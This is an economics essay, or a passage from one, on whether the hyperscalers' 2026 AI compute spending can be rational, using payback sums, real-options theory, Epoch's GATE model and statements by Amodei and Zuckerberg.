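# Can very large AI compute spending be rational under real options and preemption logic?

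## What is being spent on AI compute, and why it looks irrational

AI compute is the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. Four American companies, Amazon, Microsoft, Google (whose parent company is Alphabet) and Meta, buy a very large part of it. They are known as hyperscalers because of the size of the data centres they run. All four use compute for their own products, and all but Meta also rent it out. Their tenants include frontier labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that train the most capable models. (Google trains frontier models of its own.)

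Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lasting assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. The four companies' capex has nearly tripled in two years and has been well above what customers pay for AI. Whether a sensible company could choose to spend like this is partly a question about AI and partly one about economics. Economists have studied for decades when a firm should sink money into an uncertain project and when it should wait, a field called real options. They have also studied why rivals sometimes build too early or too much.

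### The size of the spending

By late October 2026 the four companies planned to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion over the calendar year. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, added up what each had told investors:

| Company | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of late October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
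| Microsoft | over $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

News reports of the companies' results give the same numbers. Amazon repeated its $220 billion figure when it published its third-quarter results (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*), and EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) gives the same range for Meta. Microsoft's figure fell by $5 billion during the autumn because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, and its finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

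In *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, Chang (2026) puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level. The October guidance for 2027 included no figures, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely.

These totals measure AI compute only roughly. Amazon's capex includes warehouses and delivery. Its cloud unit, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for about $51 billion of the $79 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter. Meta's capex includes principal payments on some leases. But capex also leaves out what the companies have promised to buy but not yet received. Alphabet alone reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, plus $152 billion of leases that had yet to begin and other obligations.

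Until recently, the old businesses (search, advertising, shopping, software) easily paid for this spending, but now they barely cover it. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex, and for the four companies together it fell from $209 billion to $62 billion over the year to September, by Fitzgerald's count. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's capex was 121% of the cash its operations produced. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) shows that the company covered the gap by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and that it bought back no stock. Microsoft expects its free cash flow to stay positive through its 2027 fiscal year. Outside investors therefore now bear part of the risk at some of these companies, and they can withdraw their support faster than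 a search engine's users can.

### The revenue on the other side

OpenAI, the best-known seller of AI, had annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). That is about one-fifteenth of what the four hyperscalers are spending.

The comparison is too harsh, since OpenAI is only one seller and the hyperscalers earn their return mostly elsewhere. Cloud computing sales at three of them are growing very fast. In the third quarter, AWS took in $46.0 billion, up 39%, and Google Cloud $30.7 billion, up 103%, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Microsoft disclosed Azure's revenue in dollars for the first time, and it was $33.2 billion, up 48%, as 格隆汇 reported in *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026).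 Together the three took in about $110 billion in the quarter. At that rate they would take in $440 billion a year, about $157 billion more than at the rate a year earlier.

But this comparison is too kind. Cloud revenue includes ordinary websites and databases that have nothing to do with AI, and none of the three companies' headline figures separates them out. Some of the demand also comes from labs that the clouds themselves help to fund: Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic, which has in turn promised to buy at least $110 billion of Amazon's cloud services. (Adding OpenAI's revenue to the clouds' would count some money twice, because OpenAI passes much of what it earns on to whoever supplies its compute.)

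Unlike the other companies, Meta rents no compute to outside customers, so any return has to come from better advertising or its own AI products. Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue grew 26% to $64.6 billion, but costs grew 68% and operating income fell 37%. An outsider cannot tell from these figures how much of the revenue growth the new chips caused.

### What a dollar of compute buys

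AI capex buys both short-lived computing equipment and long-lived data centres. About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which the company assigns a useful life of six years. The other 35% went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to 40 years. Microsoft spent a larger share of its latest quarterly capex on short-lived assets, roughly three quarters, mainly on processors, according to 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*. A year earlier the share was about half, and the rest went on assets that Microsoft expected to use for 15 years or more, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025).

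The six years are an accounting estimate. When a company buys a machine, it spreads the cost over the machine's expected life and records a share each year as depreciation. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026) gives the example of a $40,000 chip, which adds $10,000 a year to reported expenses if depreciated over four years and $5,000 a year if depreciated over eight, "though nothing real has changed." The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 because they overestimate how long their machines will stay useful. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive.

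Both could have a point, because a chip can keep working long after it has lost most of its value. As the cost of computing falls, a rival with newer chips can do the same work for less, so an old chip earns less even if it runs perfectly. The return on the investment depends on how many years the chip can bring in decent earnings. Nobody yet knows that for the chips now being installed, since the oldest of them are months old.

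Buildings and power hold their value for longer than chips and take far longer to get. A large connection to the electricity grid can take years. Meta has committed to lease data centres in Louisiana and Texas at an expected cost of $41 billion, with payments starting in 2029 and 2028 respectively. A company that wants to run a lot of chips at the end of the decade therefore has to commit to sites now, but can order many of the chips later. Most of the money goes to chips and is a bet on demand over roughly the next six years, while the rest is a bet on the 2030s.

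### Net present value and irreversibility

The textbook test for an investment is its net present value (NPV), which is the cash a firm expects from the investment, discounted to today, minus what the investment costs.

$$\text{NPV} = -I + \frac{C_1}{1+r} + \frac{C_2}{(1+r)^2} + \dots + \frac{C_T}{(1+r)^T}$$

Here $I$ is the outlay, $C_t$ is the cash received in year $t$ after running costs, $T$ is the number of years the asset earns money, and $r$ is the cost of capital, meaning the yearly return investors could get on an equally risky investment. A firm should invest if the NPV is positive.

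At a 10% cost of capital, a server that costs 100 and brings in 25 a year has an NPV of about +9 if it earns for six years. If it earns for only four, the owner recovers the 100 but makes no return on it, and the NPV is about −21. The dispute over chip lifetimes matters because, in this example, two more years of use turn a bad investment into a decent one.

The NPV rule compares investing now with never investing, but most firms can also wait and see. The option to wait matters little if a firm can back out of a bad investment by selling or cancelling. It matters a great deal when the investment is irreversible, meaning that the firm cannot get its money back. AI compute looks fairly irreversible. Rajgopal notes that the market for used AI chips is thin and that its prices swing with shortages and gluts. Specialised equipment may also sell for far less than it is worth to its owner. A hyperscaler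 would most want to sell in a glut, when other owners would be selling too.

A firm that makes an irreversible investment gives up the chance to learn more first. Economists call the value of that chance the option value of waiting. Investing now makes sense only if the project's net present value is large enough to make up for the lost option. AI revenue is highly uncertain, so by this reasoning the hyperscalers should be unusually slow to build. Amazon's managers told analysts that it might be more convenient to spread the capex over 25 years, but that the opportunity in front of them does not allow it.

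### A payback sum

How much revenue would the 2026 spending have to bring in? For a rough answer, take $730 billion, the middle of the range, and suppose that all of it splits the way Alphabet's does, with servers lasting six years and buildings 20. Suppose also a cost of capital of 10%, and running costs (electricity, repairs, staff) of 5% of the purchase price per year. The last two figures and the 20 years are illustrative guesses. In the first full year of use the bill comes to:

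| Cost | Working | Billions of dollars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Depreciation of servers | 65% of 730, over 6 years | 79 |
| Depreciation of buildings | 35% of 730, over 20 years | 13 |
| Cost of capital | 10% of 730 | 73 |
| Running costs | 5% of 730 | 37 |
| Revenue needed | | about 200 |

(The capital charge shrinks in later years as depreciation reduces the amount still tied up. Revenue that exactly covers these lines every year gives an NPV of zero, so this is the NPV test again, one year at a time.)

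Breaking even on a single year's purchases therefore takes about $200 billion a year of new revenue, four times what OpenAI takes in. If servers generate revenue for only three years, the figure is about $280 billion. If the four companies spend a trillion dollars in 2027, the two years' purchases together would need nearly $470 billion of extra revenue in 2028, more than the current combined sales of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, so the spending is a loss at today's revenue.

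The three clouds would have to grow about 44% a year for two years to add $470 billion in revenue by 2028. Their combined sales grew about 56% over the past year, and Amazon says AWS can grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The break-even growth rate depends heavily on the assumptions. It falls to about 36% if Meta's share of the spending is left out, since Meta has no cloud sales, and rises to about 51% if servers last four years instead of six. Including other costs of running a cloud business, like research and sales staff, would raise it further, while excluding Amazon's warehouses would lower it. The builders need growth that almost no business of this size has ever sustained, and they need it before the chips lose their value, but this calculation doesn't show that they are wrong.

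Current profits are little help in judging this spending. Google Cloud made an operating profit of $11.1 billion in the third quarter, but its costs mostly reflect the smaller purchases of earlier years. Alphabet as a whole recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation on property and equipment in that quarter but spent $51.4 billion on new assets. If it kept buying servers at that pace for six years, depreciation on servers alone would level off at about $33 billion a quarter.

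### Three meanings of "irrational"

People who call the spending irrational tend to mean one of three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

The narrowest charge of irrationality is that a company spends more than it should, given its managers' own beliefs about AI, demand and rivals. Managers could do this because they enjoy running a bigger company or because they never calculated whether the spending was worthwhile.

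A company can also reason correctly from unjustified beliefs. If managers are certain that AI revenue will double every year until 2032, building is a logical conclusion, and their mistake is being certain. Outsiders find it hard to judge whether such beliefs are justified, because reasonable people disagree widely about AI. A bad outcome doesn't prove the decision was irrational either. A project that costs 100 and has a 30% chance of paying 500 is a good bet, even though it has a 70% chance of losing everything.

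An industry can also end up worse off even though every company in it chooses sensibly. Suppose two firms each have an existing business worth 60, and each can spend 100 on compute to pursue a new market worth 150. If neither builds, each keeps its 60. If only one builds, it ends up with 110 (its 60, plus 150, minus 100), and its rival loses its existing business. If both build, they split the new market and end up with 35 each. Building is the better choice for each firm whatever the other does, so both build and finish with less than the 60 they started with. Each project looks like a blunder on its own because it costs 100 and brings in 75, but that calculation leaves out the 60 a firm would lose if only its rival built.

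Four explanations compete to account for the spending, and more than one of them can be true at once, even inside a single company.

- **Expectations:** the builders expect far more capable AI within a few years, and revenue from it that would make today's spending look cheap.
- **Options:** compute bought now gives its owner the right to take profitable steps later, such as filling a powered site with better chips, and a payback sum leaves out the worth of that right.
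- **Rivalry:** each company builds earlier or bigger than it would alone, because a rival may otherwise move first (preemption) or because spare capacity can make a rival's entry or expansion unprofitable (entry deterrence).
- **Mistake:** the companies have misjudged demand, copied one another or given their managers too free a hand, and much of the money will not come back.

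## The case that builders expect far more capable AI soon

Employers around the world pay workers roughly $50 trillion a year. If AI did a tenth of that work and its sellers kept a fifth of the value, they would take in $1 trillion a year, more than twice the $470 billion in extra revenue that the hyperscalers' 2026 and 2027 purchases would require. Both fractions are made up, but someone who expects AI to do most of the work people now do would consider them low.

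Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expects far more capable AI soon, and explained why in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei gives 90% odds that within ten years there will be a "country of geniuses in a data center", meaning AI systems that match Nobel Prize winners and can do the digital work that people do. He has a hunch, at about even odds, that it will take only one to three years. He also finds it hard to see how AI could fail to bring in trillions of dollars of revenue before 2030. On this view, it is wrong to judge today's spending by today's sales, because a data centre ordered now opens in a year or two and serves the customers of 2028.

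### What GATE's planner would spend

How much should anyone who believes this spend? The research group Epoch AI built a computer model of the world economy, GATE, that can be put to that question. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes a loop:

1. Money buys effective compute, which is the amount of calculation AI chips can do, adjusted upwards as better algorithms get more out of each calculation. Research on chips and algorithms makes effective compute cheaper, while buying a lot of it in a hurry makes it dearer.
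2. Some of the compute trains models and the rest runs them. More training widens the range of tasks AI can do. More compute for running the models puts more copies to work, which the paper counts as "digital workers".
3. People and digital workers do the tasks that, together with ordinary capital and land, produce the world's output.
4. Part of that output pays for more compute and more research.

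The second step has a simple formula. Once automation has taken off, and until it is complete, the share of tasks that AI can do is

$$f = f_0 + (1-f_0)\left(1-\frac{\log_{10}(T/C)}{\Delta}\right)$$

where $f_0$ is the share it can do at the start, $C$ is the effective compute behind the best model, $T$ is the amount needed to automate everything, and $\Delta$ is the number of tenfold increases in compute between take-off and $T$. If AI can already do 10% of tasks and $\Delta$ is 4, each tenfold increase in compute automates another 22.5% of all tasks.

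Most of the economic gain in GATE comes late in automation, because the model treats tasks as complements, so the tasks that only people can do limit total output. Suppose digital workers were free and unlimited for a share $f$ of tasks, and all human workers moved to the remaining tasks. With Epoch's default setting for these bottlenecks, the paper's formulas imply that effective labour supply would grow by a factor of $(1-f)^{-2.54}$, which is about 2.5 at 30% automation and nearly 350 at 90%.

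In GATE, a single imaginary planner divides the world's output each year between consumption and several kinds of investment, aiming to make households as well off as possible over time, with later years discounted. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the planner chose to invest $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. If full automation would be worth something like the $50 trillion that employers now pay in wages each year, getting it even a year sooner justifies very large spending.

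This first version of the planner knows exactly how far automation will go. An optional part of the model, the uncertainty add-on, takes that knowledge away. The planner now assigns probabilities to several automation curves, which coincide at first. One of them continues to full automation, and the others flatten out at some lower share of tasks. The planner picks the plan with the best average result across the curves and drops a curve once the evidence contradicts it. Since the curves coincide until one of them flattens, that evidence comes only from training bigger models. Under ordinary real options reasoning a firm can learn by waiting, but GATE's planner has to build in order to learn. (A real company could also wait and learn from what its rivals build.)

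Potlogea and Ho ran the model with even odds that automation would stop at 30% of tasks. They also added an "R&D wedge", which makes research less rewarding to its funders because they don't capture all of its benefits. Investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%. The wedge had barely changed the figure by itself, so most of the fall came from the uncertainty about automation. Fifteen percent of world output is still around $16 trillion, more than twenty times what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026.

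These numbers are not credible as forecasts. With default settings, GATE has the world economy growing 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. They can't say which flaw in the model explains most of the gap between the investment it predicts and actual investment, but they list future regulation and taxes, the cost of automating physical work, and human conformism as candidates. They still think the results should shift people somewhat towards the view that the world invests too little. When Epoch AI (2025) announced *GATE*, it recommended treating the results as a qualitative picture.

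The planner's choice may also be a poor guide to a company's. The planner counts every benefit to every household, while a company counts only what customers pay it. The R&D wedge does little to fix this, because it lowers the return on research but not the return on buying chips. Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch, notes that the paper does not present the planner's solution as a proxy for a market outcome. GATE has no competing firms or prices, and its planner can't go bankrupt. It also assumes that enough compute will eventually automate everything, even when the planner is unsure that it will. GATE therefore supports only the conditional claim that if more compute has a decent chance of leading to full automation, the possible gains are large enough to explain today's spending without rivalry or error.

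### How small a chance is enough

A much simpler sum makes a similar point for a single company. Suppose it spends 100 on compute. If far more capable AI arrives in time, the compute brings in 1,000, discounted to today. Otherwise the company rents it out for ordinary uses and gets 40. If the good case has probability $p$, the company breaks even when

$$1000p + 40(1-p) = 100, \quad \text{so} \quad p = \frac{60}{960} = 6.25\%.$$

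A company that puts the chance at 10% should build, even though it sees a 90% chance of losing 60. Heavy spending therefore doesn't require confidence that powerful AI is near, and outsiders should be careful about inferring a forecast from it. In a call that The Capitol Forum transcribed, the economist Jessica Wachter made a rough estimate of the productivity boom that would be consistent with firms' AI investment. Such an estimate can at best give an average across possible outcomes, and the most likely outcome could still be no boom.

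The 6.25% break-even probability depends on the tenfold payoff. If the good case brings in 300, the break-even probability is 23%, and if it brings in 150, it is 55%. A tenfold payoff is also much harder to imagine for a large purchase than for a small one. On the $730 billion that the hyperscalers are spending in 2026, it would require about $1.7 trillion a year in cash after running costs for six years, at a 10% cost of capital. Only AI that took over a sizeable part of the world's paid work could produce that much. The last dollar of a large purchase also probably earns less than the first, so a probability of success that justifies a company's first $50 billion may be too low to justify its next $100 billion.

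Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in an interview discussed by the technology writer M.G. Siegler that the company should "bet and act as if" superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans, will be ready in two to three years. He explained that "there's a shot at that", which is well short of a prediction.

Zuckerberg gave the fuller argument on the *Access* podcast in September 2025, as reported in *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble* (Lazarus, 2025). He said that if a company builds expecting superintelligence in three years and it takes five, the company may misspend "a couple hundred billion dollars". If it builds expecting superintelligence in five years and it arrives in three, the company will be poorly positioned for what he considers the most important technology in history. He thinks "the risk is higher" in building too slowly. He also said in the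 interview that an AI bubble was "definitely a possibility".

Zuckerberg did not say how much being out of position would cost, and the argument depends on that figure. If building too early wastes $200 billion and building too late costs $1 trillion in lost business, building for the early date is the better bet when its probability is above one in six. If being late costs only $200 billion, the early date has to be more likely than not. How much a late company loses depends largely on what its rivals do in the meantime, so this argument partly depends on the rivalry explanation. The $200 billion is at least a reasonable estimate of the loss from building too early. It is about 17 months of Meta's capex at the 2026 rate, and a server that waits two years for demand has used up a third of its six-year accounting life.

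Zuckerberg added that Meta's survival doesn't depend on AI, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on continuing to raise money. Meta's free cash flow has since turned negative, but its advertising business can still absorb a very expensive mistake. The break-even calculation relies on this, because it averages the good and bad cases as if the company will survive a loss and be able to bet again.

### Amodei's arithmetic

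Anthropic has no advertising business to fall back on. When Patel asked why a company that expects far more capable AI so soon was buying less compute than some of its competitors, Amodei answered with a calculation.

Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. Data centres take a year or two to build or reserve, so early in 2026, with annualized revenue of about $10 billion, the company had to decide how much compute it wanted for 2027. If growth continued at the same rate, annualized revenue would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could in principle order compute to match, at $1 trillion a year for five years, or $5 trillion in total. But if revenue was "even $800 billion", Amodei said, no hedge on earth could keep the company from bankruptcy. It would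 also go bankrupt if the growth came a year late, or if revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold.

Some of these cases are worse than others. The table shows how much cash Anthropic would have to find in each before revenue caught up with the $1 trillion bill, assuming that revenue kept growing at the stated rate and compute was the only cost.

| Revenue growth | Annualized revenue, end of 2027 | Cash needed until revenue catches up |
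| --- | --- | --- |
| Tenfold a year, on time | $1,000 billion | none |
| Tenfold a year, five weeks late | $800 billion | about $10 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | about $400 billion |
| Tenfold a year, one year late | $100 billion | about $610 billion |

The $800 billion case is less dangerous than Amodei made it sound. At tenfold growth, revenue passes $800 billion about five weeks before it reaches $1 trillion, and a company growing that fast could borrow the $10 billion it would be short in the meantime. If revenue stalls at $800 billion, however, the company loses $200 billion a year for five years and goes bankrupt. The year's delay bankrupts it either way, because nobody is likely to lend $610 billion to a company that has just missed its revenue forecast by 90%. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market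 listing, puts the company's cash in October 2026 at $131 billion, which would have covered the gap for less than two months.

The example is also extreme because it commits all expected revenue to compute. Elsewhere in the interview, Amodei gave a less extreme example of a lab that pays $100 billion a year for compute, uses half of it to serve customers and half for research, and takes in $150 billion. Revenue could fall a third short and still cover the compute bill. But if revenue is growing tenfold a year, a delay of only about two months would cause that shortfall, and the faster a company expects to grow, the more precisely it has to predict when the growth will come.

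### If AI is near, why not buy more?

Patel thought this caution suited moderate timelines but not Amodei's. A machine that can do whatever a Nobel Prize winner can would have a market worth trillions, so anyone who really expected one within three years would want the biggest data centre available.

Amodei's main reply was that revenue comes later than the technology. He is fairly sure when genius-level AI will arrive, but much less sure how long afterwards trillions in revenue will follow. He says it could take one or two years, or possibly five, though he doubts it will take that long. Large companies have to get new software past their lawyers and security teams, and a new medicine needs factories and regulatory approval however quickly AI invents it.

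Patel answered that real geniuses wouldn't have to wait for cautious customers. If JPMorgan didn't want to hire them, they could start companies of their own, or their owner could set them to work on AI research. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of compute would bring substantially more than $300 billion would. "If your competitor is buying a trillion, yes there is," said Patel. Amodei allowed that there would be some gain, but said that the company might go bankrupt before enjoying it: if the geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, a lab that had signed for $10 trillion of compute would be gone. (He also pointed out that nobody can produce $10 trillion of compute by 2027.)

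The bankruptcy argument is a good one, and it is strongest for people who expect the most from AI. A lab that fails in early 2028 gets nothing from AI that arrives that summer, and the more valuable that AI is, the more the lab loses. Without that loss, bankruptcy wouldn't much deter a gambler, because shareholders can't lose more than they put in. Suppose a very large purchase wins a prize of 100 if revenue arrives on time and bankrupts the company if it is late, while a smaller purchase wins 70 in either case. The large purchase is better only if revenue has more than a 70% chance of arriving on time. Amodei is close to certain that powerful AI will come within ten years but has only a hunch about which year, so he shouldn't make the large purchase. The 6.25% rule fails here because a lab that loses this bet can't make later ones.

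Patel's remark about the competitor challenges the assumption that the smaller purchase would win 70. If the lab with the most compute takes nearly the whole market, the smaller purchase might win only 10, and then a chance of just over 10% justifies risking the company. Amodei believes the smaller purchase would still win most of the prize. He argues that returns to research compute are logarithmic, so each doubling buys about the same improvement for twice the money, and he expects several labs with somewhat different products to share the market. Two people with identical timelines could therefore disagree about how much compute to buy only because they value second place differently.

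The reply about slow revenue is weaker support for the expectations explanation. If revenue can lag the technology by up to five years, a belief about when AI becomes brilliant is a fairly poor guide to when a data centre will pay for itself, and only a belief about when it will pay for itself can justify the purchase. Patel told Amodei that his worldview seemed compatible with AI being ten years away from generating trillions of dollars of value. Amodei rejected that and answered with his prediction of trillions in revenue before 2030. Patel had earlier objected that the compute Anthropic was lining up didn't match even the longest of Amodei's timelines, and Amodei pointed to the industry as a whole. By his rough figures, the industry is adding 10–15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and triples that amount each year, which would make about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10–15 billion a year per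 gigawatt, that is $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, which is roughly consistent with short timelines.

The risk of ruin can explain why a lab that expects powerful AI within three years doesn't order a trillion dollars of compute. But a lab that expected it in ten years, and worried less about bankruptcy, might order about as much as Anthropic did, so a lab's restraint is weak evidence of what it believes. The risk explains much less about the hyperscalers, whose older businesses would survive a bad bet. If they shared Amodei's expectations, they should be spending close to the limit of what they can finance. By the autumn of 2026, three of the four were spending more than their operations brought in.

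Amodei had guessed that Anthropic's growth would slow somewhat during 2026, but over the first ten months it exceeded the tenfold annual pace. Steady tenfold growth from $10 billion at the start of the year would have brought run-rate revenue to about $68 billion by the end of October. It was actually about $81 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), and by then the company had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing capacity. The danger Amodei described remains, because Anthropic has to pay for that capacity while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. According to Mowshowitz, revenue grew 45% in the third quarter, below the 78% a quarter needed to grow tenfold in a year. Growth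 was much stronger in October, but Anthropic also warned in the filing reporting it that growth may slow sharply, as Ehsan (2026) noted in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*.

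## The case that building compute buys valuable options

A company that doesn't share Amodei's expectations can still have a good reason to build. It may think far more capable AI is merely possible and want to be ready for it. In finance terms, it wants an option, which is a right to act later without an obligation to do so. The owner of a powered site can fill it with chips if demand grows and stop if it doesn't. Uncertainty makes options more valuable, because their owners profit from good surprises and can walk away from bad ones. Almost everything about AI demand is uncertain, so by this argument a payback calculation greatly undervalues compute.

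But a company that hasn't built anything also has an option, which is to build later. Uncertainty makes that option more valuable too. In the standard models, this second effect is usually larger, so more uncertainty means less building now.

### Why uncertainty usually favours waiting

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck 1990) gives the example of a firm that can build a factory to make one widget a year forever. The factory costs $800 and takes no time to build. Widgets sell for $100 this year. Next year the price will move to either $150 or $50, with equal odds, and stay there.

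At a 10% discount rate, the factory's expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now has an NPV of $300. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises has a higher NPV, $386. The firm gives up this year's widget but avoids a 50% chance of owning an $800 factory that is worth $550. Building now would be better only if the factory cost less than $642 or the chance of a price rise were above 88%.

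The size of the good outcome makes no difference to this comparison. If the higher price were $1,500 instead of $150, waiting would still be $86 better, because the firm that waits also builds when the price rises. Ben Bernanke called this the "bad news principle" (Abel, Dixit and colleagues, 1995, *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*). The chance that AI will be worth trillions therefore gives a company a reason to build eventually, but a reason to build this year only if it would miss some of the trillions by starting late.

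Most projects change in value all the time instead of once. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out when a firm should build in that case. Let $V$ be what the project's future cash would be worth today if the firm built now, and $I$ the cost of building, which the firm can't recover. $V$ moves at random with volatility $\sigma$, the standard deviation of its yearly percentage changes. The firm can build whenever it likes, and it needs to find the investment trigger $V^*$, the value of $V$ at which it should stop waiting. The solution has three steps:

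1. While the firm waits, the option pays nothing, so its owner's whole return has to come from growth in the option's value. That condition, together with the fact that the option is worthless when $V$ is zero, implies that the option is worth $AV^b$, where $A$ and $b$ are constants.
2. At the trigger the firm swaps the option for the project, so $A(V^*)^b = V^* - I$.
3. Both sides of that equation must also be rising at the same rate there, so $bA(V^*)^{b-1} = 1$. Otherwise the firm could do better by building slightly earlier or later.

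Combining the last two steps gives

$$V^* = \frac{b}{b-1}\,I, \qquad b = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} + \sqrt{\left(\frac{r-\delta}{\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}\right)^2 + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

Here $r$ is the risk-free interest rate. The payout rate $\delta$ measures what a year of waiting costs, as a share of $V$. It equals the return investors require on the project minus the growth they expect in its value. As long as waiting costs something, $b$ is above 1 and the trigger is above the cost of building. With an interest rate of 4%, the formula gives these triggers, as multiples of $I$:

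| Volatility | Payout rate 4% | Payout rate 8% | Payout rate 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 60% | 6.3 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

With a volatility of 20%, about that of the stock market, and a payout rate of 4%, $b$ is exactly 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. At 40% volatility, $b$ is about 1.37, and the project has to be worth about 3.7 times its cost. If the cost of capital is 10%, a server that costs 100 and lasts six years breaks even at about 23 a year. To be worth twice its cost, it has to bring in about 46 a year.

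The payout rate matters about as much as the volatility, and for AI compute it could be well above 4%. Suppose a cloud company has customers queuing for capacity but expects the shortage to ease. A data centre that opens next year will then be worth less than one that opens today, and waiting is expensive. At a payout rate of 20%, the trigger for a project with 40% volatility falls from 3.7 times its cost to about 1.5 times. (A risk that the opportunity vanishes altogether, for instance because a rival takes it, also lowers the trigger, as McDonald and Siegel's 1982 working paper showed.)

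There is some evidence that firms behave as the theory predicts. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that American manufacturers invested less when uncertainty was higher. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* found that the theory fits both the size and the timing of capacity decisions at Canadian copper mines. Few managers calculate $b$, but *Entry in the Presence of Dueling Options* suggests that they may take account of option value intuitively. Copper mines and factories are very different from AI, so I expect only the direction of the effect to carry over. Even that makes the hyperscalers' spending look unusual for companies facing this much uncertainty.

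### When the right to expand is worth paying for

In *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice*, Dixit and Pindyck (1997) restate the argument of their 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*. They argue that waiting is valuable if future profits are uncertain, if the firm can't recover all its costs, and if it can choose when to invest. AI compute clearly meets the first condition and mostly meets the second. Anyone who defends building now on option grounds therefore has to show that a company can't delay without losing much.

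Building compute can buy a valuable option if it creates an opportunity that only early builders will get. Economists call an investment with this kind of payoff a growth option. Suppose a first data centre costs 100 and earns 90, but gives only its owner the right to spend another 200 on an expansion next year. The expansion will be worth either 300 or 100, with equal odds. The owner expands only in the good case, so the right to expand is worth 50, which turns a loss of 10 on the first data centre into a gain of 40. If the two outcomes are instead 400 and zero, the right is worth 100 and the gain rises to 90. In this example, more uncertainty makes building more attractive.

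The first data centre is worth building only if the later expansion depends on it. If the company could make the same expansion next year without the first data centre, it would have the 50 anyway and would lose 10 by building early.

Kulatilaka and Perotti's *Strategic Growth Options* (1998) studies markets with few competitors, where investing early makes a firm better at exploiting later growth. The firm captures a larger share of the market because rivals either stay out or produce less. When this advantage is strong, greater uncertainty encourages investment. A frontier lab might claim such an advantage if it learns from training one model how to train the next, or if customers who start with its products tend to stay. Buying compute early gives a much smaller advantage if customers can switch easily and rivals quickly learn the same techniques.

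Abel and colleagues make the distinction precise. They split the value today of one more unit of capacity, $q$, into three parts:

$$q = N + \gamma P - \gamma C$$

$N$ is what the unit would be worth if the firm could never buy or sell capacity again. $P$ is the value of the right to resell the unit later, and $C$ is the value of the right to buy it later instead of now. The factor $\gamma$ discounts future values to today. A firm should keep adding capacity until $q$ falls to the price of a unit.

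The value of the option to expand later, $C$, has a minus sign because each unit a firm buys today uses up the chance to buy that unit after learning more. The right to expand later therefore makes a firm *less* willing to build now, whereas a right to resell makes it more willing. The claim that compute gives its owner "the option to expand" is an argument for building only if the company would otherwise lack that option. Where later expansion is difficult or expensive, because land or permits are scarce, $C$ is small and building early makes more sense.

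Dixit and Pindyck note that technical progress can make it cheaper to expand later, and this may well happen with chips. Suppose a server costs 100 and brings in 25 a year, an equally good one will cost 75 next year, and the cost of capital is 10%. A company that waits a year saves 35 (25 from the price cut and 10 in interest) but loses 25 of revenue, so it should wait even if it is certain about demand. The 25% price fall is only an illustration, and in a chip shortage prices may not fall at all, which would remove this reason for waiting.

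Power supply is slow to expand. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) reports that lead times for new gas turbines had reached five to seven years by September 2026. PJM, which operates the grid across 13 American states and the District of Columbia, raised its demand forecast for 2028–29 by about 2 gigawatts, largely because of data centres. But its capacity auction in July 2026 attracted only about half a gigawatt of new supply for 2028–29.

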